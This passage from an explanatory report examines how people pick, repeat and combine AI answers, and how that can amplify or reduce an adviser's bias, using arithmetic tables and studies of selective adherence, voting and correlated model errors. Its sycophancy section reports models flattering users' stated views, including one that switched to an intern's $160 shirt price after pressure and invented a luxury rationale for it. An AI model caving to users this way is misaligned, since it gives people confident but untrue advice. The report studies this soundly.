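Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also describe their own result as confirmation bias, because people changed their diagnosis in only 1.2 percent of the trials in which the advice agreed with them. That is weak evidence, since even an unbiased person has no reason to change an answer that the adviser has endorsed. Agreement also raised people's confidence while contradiction barely changed it, which is stronger evidence of the bias.

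People might also rely more on an adviser that has agreed with them before. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested this with 493 people who predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The researchers switched between two models, each right 66 percent of the time, so that the advice matched a participant's predictions on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. In the next round, everyone saw predictions from the same model, and the earlier agreement had little effect on how much they relied on it.

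Professionals who follow advice selectively may improve decisions or make them worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers screening calls to a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed it incorrectly. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode bail recommendations to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Lee and colleagues, who review both studies, note that this discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

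People may also accept one kind of advice more readily for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Participants skeptical of AI caught more errors, but paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

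How far advice moves a decision may also depend on temptation. In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) re-examined an experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty increased it by about 15 percent, while advice encouraging honesty had no significant effect. An adviser that gave each kind of advice half the time would have made people less honest on average.

### What unequal acceptance does to the adviser's bias

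A simple model separates the adviser's bias from the effect of how people use the advice. Suppose people choose between A and B, and the adviser recommends A in a share q of cases. People accept advice to choose A at rate a and advice to choose B at rate b. Without advice, a share h would choose A.

After advice to choose A, a person chooses A either by accepting the advice or by rejecting it and preferring A anyway, which gives a + (1 − a)h. After advice to choose B, a person chooses A only by rejecting the advice and preferring A, which gives (1 − b)h. Weighting these by how often each recommendation occurs gives

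share choosing A = q[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − q)(1 − b)h

Suppose an adviser recommends A 55 percent of the time and B the rest. People accept 80 percent of A-advice and 50 percent of B-advice. Without advice they split evenly between A and B, and they do the same when they reject advice. They therefore choose A 90 percent of the time after A-advice and 25 percent of the time after B-advice, so the overall share choosing A is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.25, or 60.75 percent. If A and B should be chosen equally often, these decisions are more biased than the adviser's average answer.

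Most of the bias comes from the people, however. With an adviser that recommended A exactly half the time, the share would still be 57.5 percent. The adviser's 5-point bias adds only 3.25 points, and people's greater willingness to accept A adds the other 7.5. If they accepted both kinds of advice at the same rate of 65 percent, the share would be 53.25 percent. Any other common rate would also keep it between the people's own 50 percent and the adviser's 55 percent.

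Each extra point of bias in the adviser changes the final share by a(1 − h) + bh points. This number is an average of the two acceptance rates, so it cannot exceed 1. When those rates are fixed, the final share therefore shifts by at most the adviser's full bias, and usually by less. In the bridge experiment the corresponding figure was 0.38, so a 5-point bias in ChatGPT's answers would have shifted judgments by about 2 points.

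The formula has no term for inconsistency. If h and the acceptance rates were the same in every case, an adviser that always recommended A in the same 55 percent of cases and B in the rest would also lead to 60.75 percent. The variable adviser therefore causes no amplification compared with an equally biased but consistent one. The result would differ if the consistent adviser always said the choice was close and people decided for themselves, because they would stay at 50 percent.

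The formula also implies that selective adherence introduces a new bias only if it is easier to persuade people to choose one option than the other, for instance because that option fits a widely held stereotype or takes less work. People who already prefer A choose it after A-advice whether or not they "accept" the advice, so the rate a has an effect only among people who prefer B. Likewise, b has an effect only among people who prefer A. If both groups are equally stubborn, the two rates are equal, and stubbornness alone introduces no new bias.

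In Ikeda's surgeon question, advice to choose the man changed people's decisions, but advice to choose the woman apparently did not. Ikeda takes this as a sign that advice can reinforce stereotypes, but much the same pattern could appear if people accepted both kinds of advice equally often. If the man's share started at 21.6 percent and people accepted 30 percent of the advice in either direction, advice to choose him would raise his share by 23.5 points. Advice to choose the woman would lower it by only 6.5, because most people already preferred her. With about 110 people in each group, the study could easily have missed the smaller change.

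### When only an extreme answer leads to action

Acceptance rates can vary. Many people act on a score only if it passes a cut-off, as when a caseworker opens an investigation because a risk score is high. The chance of acting then depends on how far the score is from its average, so variability can change the effect of a bias even if the bias stays the same.

Suppose two groups of people pose the same risk, but the adviser's scores average 0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Scores vary randomly around these averages in a bell curve, and the caseworker flags everyone who scores above a cut-off.

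| Cut-off | Standard deviation of the noise | First group flagged | Second group flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.016% | 0.01 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 42.1% | 57.9% | 15.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 8.0 points |

With the high cut-off, doubling the noise widens the gap about a hundredfold. A perfectly consistent adviser with the same averages would flag nobody, so the variability amplifies the bias here. With a cut-off of 0.1, which lies between the two averages, doubling the noise halves the gap. A perfectly consistent adviser would then produce the largest possible gap, because it would flag everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

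When the difference between groups is small, more noise widens the gap until the standard deviation reaches the distance from the group averages to the cut-off. After that, more noise narrows it. In the example with a cut-off of 2, the gap is widest at a standard deviation of about 1.9.

Whether noise appears to widen or narrow the difference between groups can also depend on how an auditor measures it. With the high cut-off, members of the second group are five times as likely as members of the first to be over it when the noise is low, but only 1.6 times as likely when the noise is high. The ratio falls even though the gap in percentage points grows, because the noise pushes many more people in both groups over the cut-off.

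These figures are arithmetic and apply only where people use a cut-off. The admissions office did not use one at any stage, so the small effect Lee and colleagues found may not hold in offices that do.

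## What happens when people ask again until they like the answer?

A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can open a new conversation and ask again. The new answer may be random, but the person chooses among the answers systematically. The manager in the earlier example asked twice and kept the lower figure, so the manager's offers were more biased than the chatbot's answers. Asking more times can lower the figure further.

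### The lowest or highest of several answers

Suppose a chatbot's salary advice follows a bell curve centered 2 percent below the market rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. An employer asks several times and uses the lowest figure. A candidate does the same and uses the highest. The most extreme of several draws from a bell curve lies a known distance from the center on average, which gives these results:

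| Number of answers | Average distance of the extreme from the center, in standard deviations | Employer's figure, relative to the market rate | Candidate's figure, relative to the market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | −6.2% | +2.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | −7.8% | +3.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | −9.7% | +5.7% |

Choosing among five answers moves the figure by 5.8 points whatever the chatbot's bias, so selection adds to the bias rather than multiplying it. An employer with an unbiased chatbot would end up 5.8 percent below the market rate. A consistent chatbot with a bias of −2 percent would leave both the employer and the candidate at −2 percent, so variability has amplified the bias in the employer's offers.

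With three or more answers, the candidate's figure is also further from the market rate than the chatbot's average answer, but in the opposite direction. Asking again therefore amplifies the model's bias only when that bias favors what the user already wants.

Suppose a chatbot's salary figures average less for women than for men but vary equally. The gap grows if an employer accepts the first figure for a man but asks five times for a woman and keeps the lowest. This would add an average of 1.16 standard deviations to the gap, about twice the largest gap Born and colleagues found in the salary advice. If the employer keeps the lowest of five figures for everyone, both averages fall by the same amount and the gap does not change.

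People may also stop at the first answer they like instead of collecting a fixed number. An employer who stops at the first figure at least 5 percent below the market rate needs 3.6 tries on average and ends up 8.1 percent below. With an unbiased chatbot, the same employer would need 6.3 tries and end up 7.6 percent below. The chatbot's 2 points of bias mainly reduce the number of tries. They change the final figure by only half a point because the employer's own target largely determines it.

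### Asking until the answer is yes

When the answer is yes or no, asking again can widen a gap between groups even if the user treats everyone alike. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve applications and asks a chatbot about each one until it says yes. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the chatbot approves an application from the first group 10 percent of the time and one from the second 15 percent. If each try is independent and has probability p of approval, the chance of at least one yes in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

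| Maximum number of tries | First group approved | Second group approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 19.0% | 27.8% | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 55.6% | 14.7 points |
| 8 | 57.0% | 72.8% | 15.8 points |
| 20 | 87.8% | 96.1% | 8.3 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 0.5 points |

The gap between the two chances of approval roughly triples after five tries, peaks at eight and then shrinks, because nearly everyone eventually gets a yes. If approval were already likely, the gap would shrink from the start. With chances of 80 and 85 percent, for example, a second try cuts it from 5 percentage points to 1.75. A second try widens the gap only if the two chances on a single try add up to less than 100 percent.

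With the same chatbot and the same bias, the gap also depends on the officer's motive. An officer who is looking for a reason to refuse, and approves only if two answers in a row are yes, would approve 1 percent of the first group and 2.25 percent of the second, a gap of 1.25 points.

A consistent adviser could also approve 10 and 15 percent of the two groups, by always approving the same applications. Asking again would leave the gap at 5 points. Real models fall somewhere in between. In the tests of call grading described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on an identical rerun, so a user who only repeated the question would have received the same answer each time, though they could still have changed the wording or the model.

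### How much choice real models offer

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a determined user could change a result by rewording the prompt and switching models. Social scientists now use language models to label large numbers of texts, for instance to mark sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The study defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of the researcher's choice of model or prompt.

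The team repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and five to seven reasonable prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the conclusion from human labels as correct. They set the temperature to zero, so the variation came from the choice of model and prompt rather than from random sampling.

Someone who deliberately chose which model and prompt to use could support almost any conclusion. When the human labels showed no significant difference between two sets of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses. When there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent. Some combination also nearly always gave the right conclusion, so a reader who sees only the chosen combination has little chance of telling an honest analysis from a manipulated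 one.

Accidental errors were less frequent but still common. A researcher who picked a prompt at random had an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of about 31 percent with the best models and 50 percent with the smallest. The effect of selection is clearest when the models and the type of error are held constant. With any one of the seven best models, a random prompt produced a false positive 26 to 30 percent of the time, while a researcher free to search through all seven could find a false positive for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses.

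That figure is lower than the formula for independent tries predicts. Seven models with at least five prompts each make at least 35 combinations. If each had an independent 27 percent chance of a false positive, a search would almost always find one. It found none for about 30 percent of the hypotheses, so the combinations must often have been right or wrong together. For the same reason, the tables above may overstate what a user gains from asking several similar models.

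These results show what a researcher could do, but they don't measure how many researchers do it. Some of the "wrong" conclusions are also small changes in borderline results, since errors were most common when the human labels gave a result close to the significance threshold. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the answer follows the user's wording

Besides asking again, users can make a welcome answer more likely by saying what they want, because language models tend to support the view a user has expressed. This tendency is called sycophancy.

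Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured both kinds of variation on the same question. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the retail price of a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Over 1,000 identical requests, Claude's answers averaged $63.71 with a standard deviation of $4.72, and GPT's averaged $56.97 with a standard deviation of $5.35. If the answers followed a bell curve, the highest of five would average about $69 from Claude and $63 from GPT. (The curve is only a rough guide, since a third of Claude's answers were exactly $65.)

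Mentioning a price in the first message had at least as large an effect as asking again. When the prompt added that someone had suggested $78, Claude's average rose by $6.41, slightly more than a user would gain by picking the highest of five answers. With a suggested price of $70, GPT's average rose by $11.42. A user would need to pick the highest of nearly 40 answers to gain that much.

Users who are evenly divided between wanting high prices and wanting low ones can still get biased advice if a model responds more to one group's suggestions than to the other's. A suggestion of $47 lowered GPT's average recommendation by only $4.51, much less than a suggestion of $70 raised it. If half of GPT's users suggested the low price and half the high one, its average recommendation would rise by about $3.50. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's average by $5.38, about as much as the high suggestion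 raised it, so the two effects would nearly cancel out.

Suggestions had more effect after the model had answered. The researchers asked the model whether it was sure, told it that someone had suggested a different price, and repeated the suggestion up to four more times in increasingly assertive terms. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model switched to exactly the suggested price.

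| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 / $26 | 83.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6 | 100 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $78 / $70 | 97.5 | 100 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| $160 / $160 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

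The models resisted implausible suggestions, but users could push Claude much further than the others. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and explained that the shirt's cotton, certification and guarantee placed it among luxury basics. A manager who saw only the second answer would find a confident argument for the intern's price. Claude was also much more willing to accept an unreasonably high price than one below cost, so a persistent user would be more likely to get it to agree to a price that is too high than to one that is too low.

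Repeated challenges are not independent tries. If every challenge had the same 12.6 percent chance of success as the first, about 49 percent of Claude's conversations would have ended at $160 after five challenges. The actual figure was 83.4 percent, so the later, more forceful challenges worked better. For GPT at $70, independent tries would have produced 86 percent, but only 68.1 percent of conversations ended there, which suggests that conversations in which the first challenge failed were harder to change.

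Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe this as the effect of asking "Are you sure?", but every challenge also included a price, so the experiment does not show the effect of the question alone. Neither model was its company's strongest. No people took part, so the experiment also does not show whether users would act on the answers they had steered the model toward.

### Does agreeable advice change decisions?

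Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied that question with 1,510 people in the United States. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

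The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without advice, the final choices of the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot narrowed that difference by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the advice would push the groups further apart.

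The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave people useful information. Advice made answers more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Users may also expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

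Sycophancy still removed most of the moderating effect of the advice. The chatbot with the extra instruction raised supporting considerations 77 percent of the time, and the convergence almost disappeared. The remaining 0.03 standard deviations could be due to chance. More flattery did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

Commercial chatbots seem closer to the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as one-sided as the chatbot with the extra instruction. Participants also found that chatbot slightly less useful, so companies have little reason to copy it.

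In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI or another person, or without advice. They rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the conditions.

These experiments make it less likely that ordinary sycophancy exaggerates most decisions, but they provide less evidence about users who keep asking until they get the answer they want. Participants had one short conversation per decision and nothing to gain from a particular recommendation, whereas an employer may want a low figure to justify an offer. The convergence result also doesn't rule out a bias in the model itself. If a chatbot pushed everyone toward riskier investments, people with opposite leanings could still move closer together while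 their average choice became riskier.

### How often do people ask again?

There is little direct evidence. *Confirming Our Biases?*, a 2026 paper on language models and confirmation bias, says it is "largely unexplored" how much users reinforce their own biases through these systems. Records of real conversations show that people often send a second message, but don't show that they are looking for a more agreeable answer.

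The closest measure of how often people ask again comes from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In conversations with more than one user message, 4.8 percent of the messages repeated a request with nothing new, or about one repeat for every six such conversations. In another 26.5 percent, users tried again with feedback or clarification. The 4.8 percent figure probably misses some attempts to get a different answer, because the researchers counted a substantially reworded request as a new one.

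In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied writing sessions in WildChat and Bing Copilot from 2023 and 2024. Restating the request and asking for more outputs were among the most common follow-ups. But many people who asked for more wanted a catchier product name or email subject line, and choosing the best of ten names is a sensible use of variation.

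More recent figures have the same problem. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), a study of a creative assistant, 44.4 percent of chat users reformulated their requests, mostly to change a design they had just seen. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting users' reports about chatbots, 69.2 percent of conversations about planning and advice included a follow-up. Across all tasks, users reported failures in 30 percent of conversations with follow-ups and 12 percent of those without, so many people may have kept asking because the first answer was poor.

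Some people admit to searching for the answer they want. One participant in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026), a study of people who teach themselves with chatbots, told interviewers, "I sometimes keep tweaking my prompts until ChatGPT gives me what I expected". One interview cannot show how common this is, and the conversation counts do not show which answer people acted on, so the number of tries to assume in the tables above is still a guess.

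## Does comparing several AI answers correct the bias or entrench it?

Someone who asks a chatbot the same question several times can combine the answers instead of keeping the one they like best, for example by averaging numbers or taking the majority verdict. Averaging leaves the adviser's bias unchanged, but voting can increase or reduce it.

### Averaging numbers

If an adviser has a bias b and its answers vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average of n answers has

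mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

More answers shrink only the second term. With a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, the results are:

| Answers averaged | Mean squared error | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 14% |
| 5 | 9 | 44% |
| 25 | 5 | 80% |
| 100 | 4.25 | 94% |

The average of 25 answers is much more accurate than a single answer and no more biased. But most of its remaining error is bias, and the close agreement between such averages can make them seem more accurate than they are. If the answers follow a bell curve, the usual 95 percent margin of error calculated from 25 answers would exclude the right value about half the time. With 100 answers, the margin would be narrower and would exclude the right value 98 percent of the time.

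### Taking a vote

Suppose an adviser answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60 percent of the time, and each answer is independent. The majority of several answers is then wrong more often than a single answer. If the adviser is wrong only 40 percent of the time, taking the majority lowers the error rate by as much as it raised it in the first case.

| Number of answers | Majority wrong, if each answer is wrong 60% of the time | Majority wrong, if each answer is wrong 40% of the time |
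|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |

Voting favors the modal answer, whether or not it is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls it a "mode amplifier".

When an adviser's most common answer is wrong, variability amplifies the bias relative to both baselines defined earlier. If a consistent adviser is always wrong on 60 percent of cases and always right on the rest, a person who follows the majority of its answers is wrong 60 percent of the time, however often they ask. With an adviser that has a 60 percent chance of being wrong on every case, the same person is wrong 75 percent of the time after 11 answers.

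Voting can also widen or narrow a gap between groups. Suppose a chatbot approves loans for 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another, though the two are equally creditworthy. If its answers to each application vary independently at those rates, a majority vote of 11 answers would approve 37 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second, widening the gap from 10 points to 27. If the approval rates were 10 and 15 percent, a majority vote of three answers would narrow the gap from 5 points to about 3, because it would reject nearly everyone in both groups.

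When a question has more than two possible answers, an adviser can be wrong most of the time and a vote among its answers can still be right. If it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and six different wrong answers 10 percent of the time each, a vote over many answers will nearly always be right. But if the other 60 percent are all the same wrong answer, the vote will nearly always be wrong. As answers accumulate, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the adviser's most likely answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit a "modal ceiling", and asking more times cannot raise it.

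Voting can raise average accuracy while doing harm on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models from 2024 the same 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting raised the average accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions, counting even tiny declines. The average rose because the gains, though less common, were larger, reaching 66 percentage points on one question.

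More capable models are wrong less often, but their wrong answers may be more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Switching the mode changes how the model answers but not the model itself. For example, if a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are "12", three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50 percent.

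Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, across five tests and both model sizes. For the smaller model on a mathematics test, it rose from 38 to 51 percent. But reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 37 percent to 14 percent. The two effects roughly offset each other. On the mathematics test, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to expose them.

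### Asking different models

A user might try to escape one model's bias by consulting several models. This works only as far as the models err on different cases. If the errors of k equally variable advisers have an average correlation of ρ, their average is worth only as much as that of a smaller number of independent advisers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This number replaces n in the formula for averaging. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many advisers the user adds.

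In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

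All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The shared errors also leaned toward contradiction. In about half of them, the models labeled a pair a contradiction when the human majority did not, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of all the pairs. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so not every departure from the human majority is a clear mistake.

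*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a larger set of models, found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

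Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés. Each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, that figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some overlap between rankings is reasonable because every employer was filling the same job, but if one model undervalues an applicant, the others won't necessarily rank that applicant higher.

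With two advisers, the risk is that both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two advisers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 percent of false claims are accepted by both. That share rises to 8 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports for the text answers of 15 open models.

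Pairing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues inferred verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text, models from different families were less correlated on average than models from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the activity.

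### What people do with a panel of advisers

People who see several answers may not average them or count votes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use multiple answers in a Japanese-language online experiment with 348 participants. Each participant judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered alone, read the advice and answered again.

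In the main part of the experiment, 260 people saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple prediction programs called decision trees, not chatbots, and each was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The researchers did not give the advisers a common bias.

Having three advisers instead of one improved participants' accuracy in two of the tasks. In the income task, participants were right 73.7 percent of the time with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one. The reoffending task showed no significant difference, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. If three equally accurate advisers had made errors independently, their majority would have been correct 78 percent of the time. But these advisers learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped.

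Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table shows what people did in the three-adviser condition when they first disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to the majority in a 2–1 split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
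| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advice thus produced more over-reliance when it was wrong. It was also more often right, so following it more readily was partly sensible.

With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67 to 38 percent in the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent in the dating task. The drop in the income task, from 88 to 74 percent, was not significant. When the panel split 3–2, the advice did not improve accuracy in any task, and people became less confident in two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. But a 3–2 majority also carries little information, so even people who were not confused would have gained little from it.

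The researchers randomly assigned the number of advisers but not how much the advisers agreed. Unanimous panels were more common on easy cases, so part of the difference in behavior may come from how easy the cases were.

A calculation with the income figures suggests how a panel could pass on a bias. Suppose A and B should be chosen equally often, people start out evenly split and switch toward either option equally readily, and each adviser independently recommends A 60 percent of the time.

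| Advice | Share choosing A | Bias in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| Three advisers whose answers vary independently | 59.6% | 9.6 points |
| Three advisers that always agree, with the same overall lean | 58.4% | 8.4 points |

Most of the increase comes from a panel's stronger influence. Variability adds another 1.2 points, because taking a majority strengthens the lean more than split panels weaken people's response. The three situations rank in the same order with the switching rates from the other two tasks. The result is still hypothetical, since nobody in the experiment faced advisers with this bias.

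A person who acted only on unanimous advice would be even more exposed to the bias. Three such advisers, when they all agree, recommend A 77 percent of the time, and with five the figure rises to 88 percent.

### When one model's answers disagree

In an earlier experiment, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The passages were adapted from GPT-3.5's answers and named either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany. Participants then answered comprehension questions.

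Contradictory passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities. They raised comprehension scores among people who read two passages but had no detectable effect on the scores of those who read three. Some participants said the contradiction made them read more carefully. People did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong, so the order of the answers can also affect the result.

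Of 19 people who had known the right answer and then read only wrong passages, 18 gave the wrong answer afterwards, including all three who read just one passage. When two of three passages were wrong, 11 of 16 people who had known the right answer gave a wrong one. These groups are small, and because the questions tested reading comprehension, some people may have answered from the passages rather than from their own beliefs.

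Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, GPT-4's answers in two formats, one answer to a question and ten at once. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In interviews, participants interpreted disagreement among the model's answers in opposite ways. One thought the variety showed how much the model knew, while another concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Matching answers reassured people, and one participant took them as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source.

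Counting answers would have misled participants on a logic puzzle that asked which of three people had an elder brother. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers began by naming Keira, who was the oldest in her family.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among advisers is evidence for an answer only if they are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. In the test of business hypotheses described earlier, ChatGPT answered "true" about 84 percent of the time when research had not supported the hypothesis. Even if it had answered "true" every time research *had* supported one, a single "true" would raise the odds that the hypothesis was supported by a factor of only about 1.2 (100/84).

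How well agreement predicts accuracy also varies between models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate-course participants collected from OpenAI models released in 2025. On most of the science questions that Bahuguna also used, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. In those cases, the majority answer was right 52 percent of the time, only slightly above its 48 percent across all the science questions. In a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, accuracy rose from 63 to 80 percent when the answers strongly agreed.

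Agreement between models can be better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for majority verdicts overall. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both missed, about twice as often as expected by chance. A few of these matches may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

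Agreement among AI answers is more convincing if it holds after a change that would expose a likely bias. When Ding put the options in different orders, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice stayed the same on only 35 percent of the questions. Part of the earlier agreement therefore came from the position of the options, not their content.

A user can also reverse the question. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model also consistently rejected the true claim. If both models do this, their answers match and neither contradicts itself, so only evidence from outside the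 models can reveal the error.

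## Do people notice that the advice is inconsistent or biased?

People can discount unreliable advice only if they notice that something is wrong with it. They may notice a contradiction in a single conversation, but they can detect bias only across many answers, and most users see too few.

### Contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of those. Participants who noticed a contradiction often took it as a warning and asked more questions. One participant saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, checked the details over three more rounds, and reached the right answer.

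The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants never learned which of its answers were right. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 percent, but also with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. Sources were more useful because, without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent.

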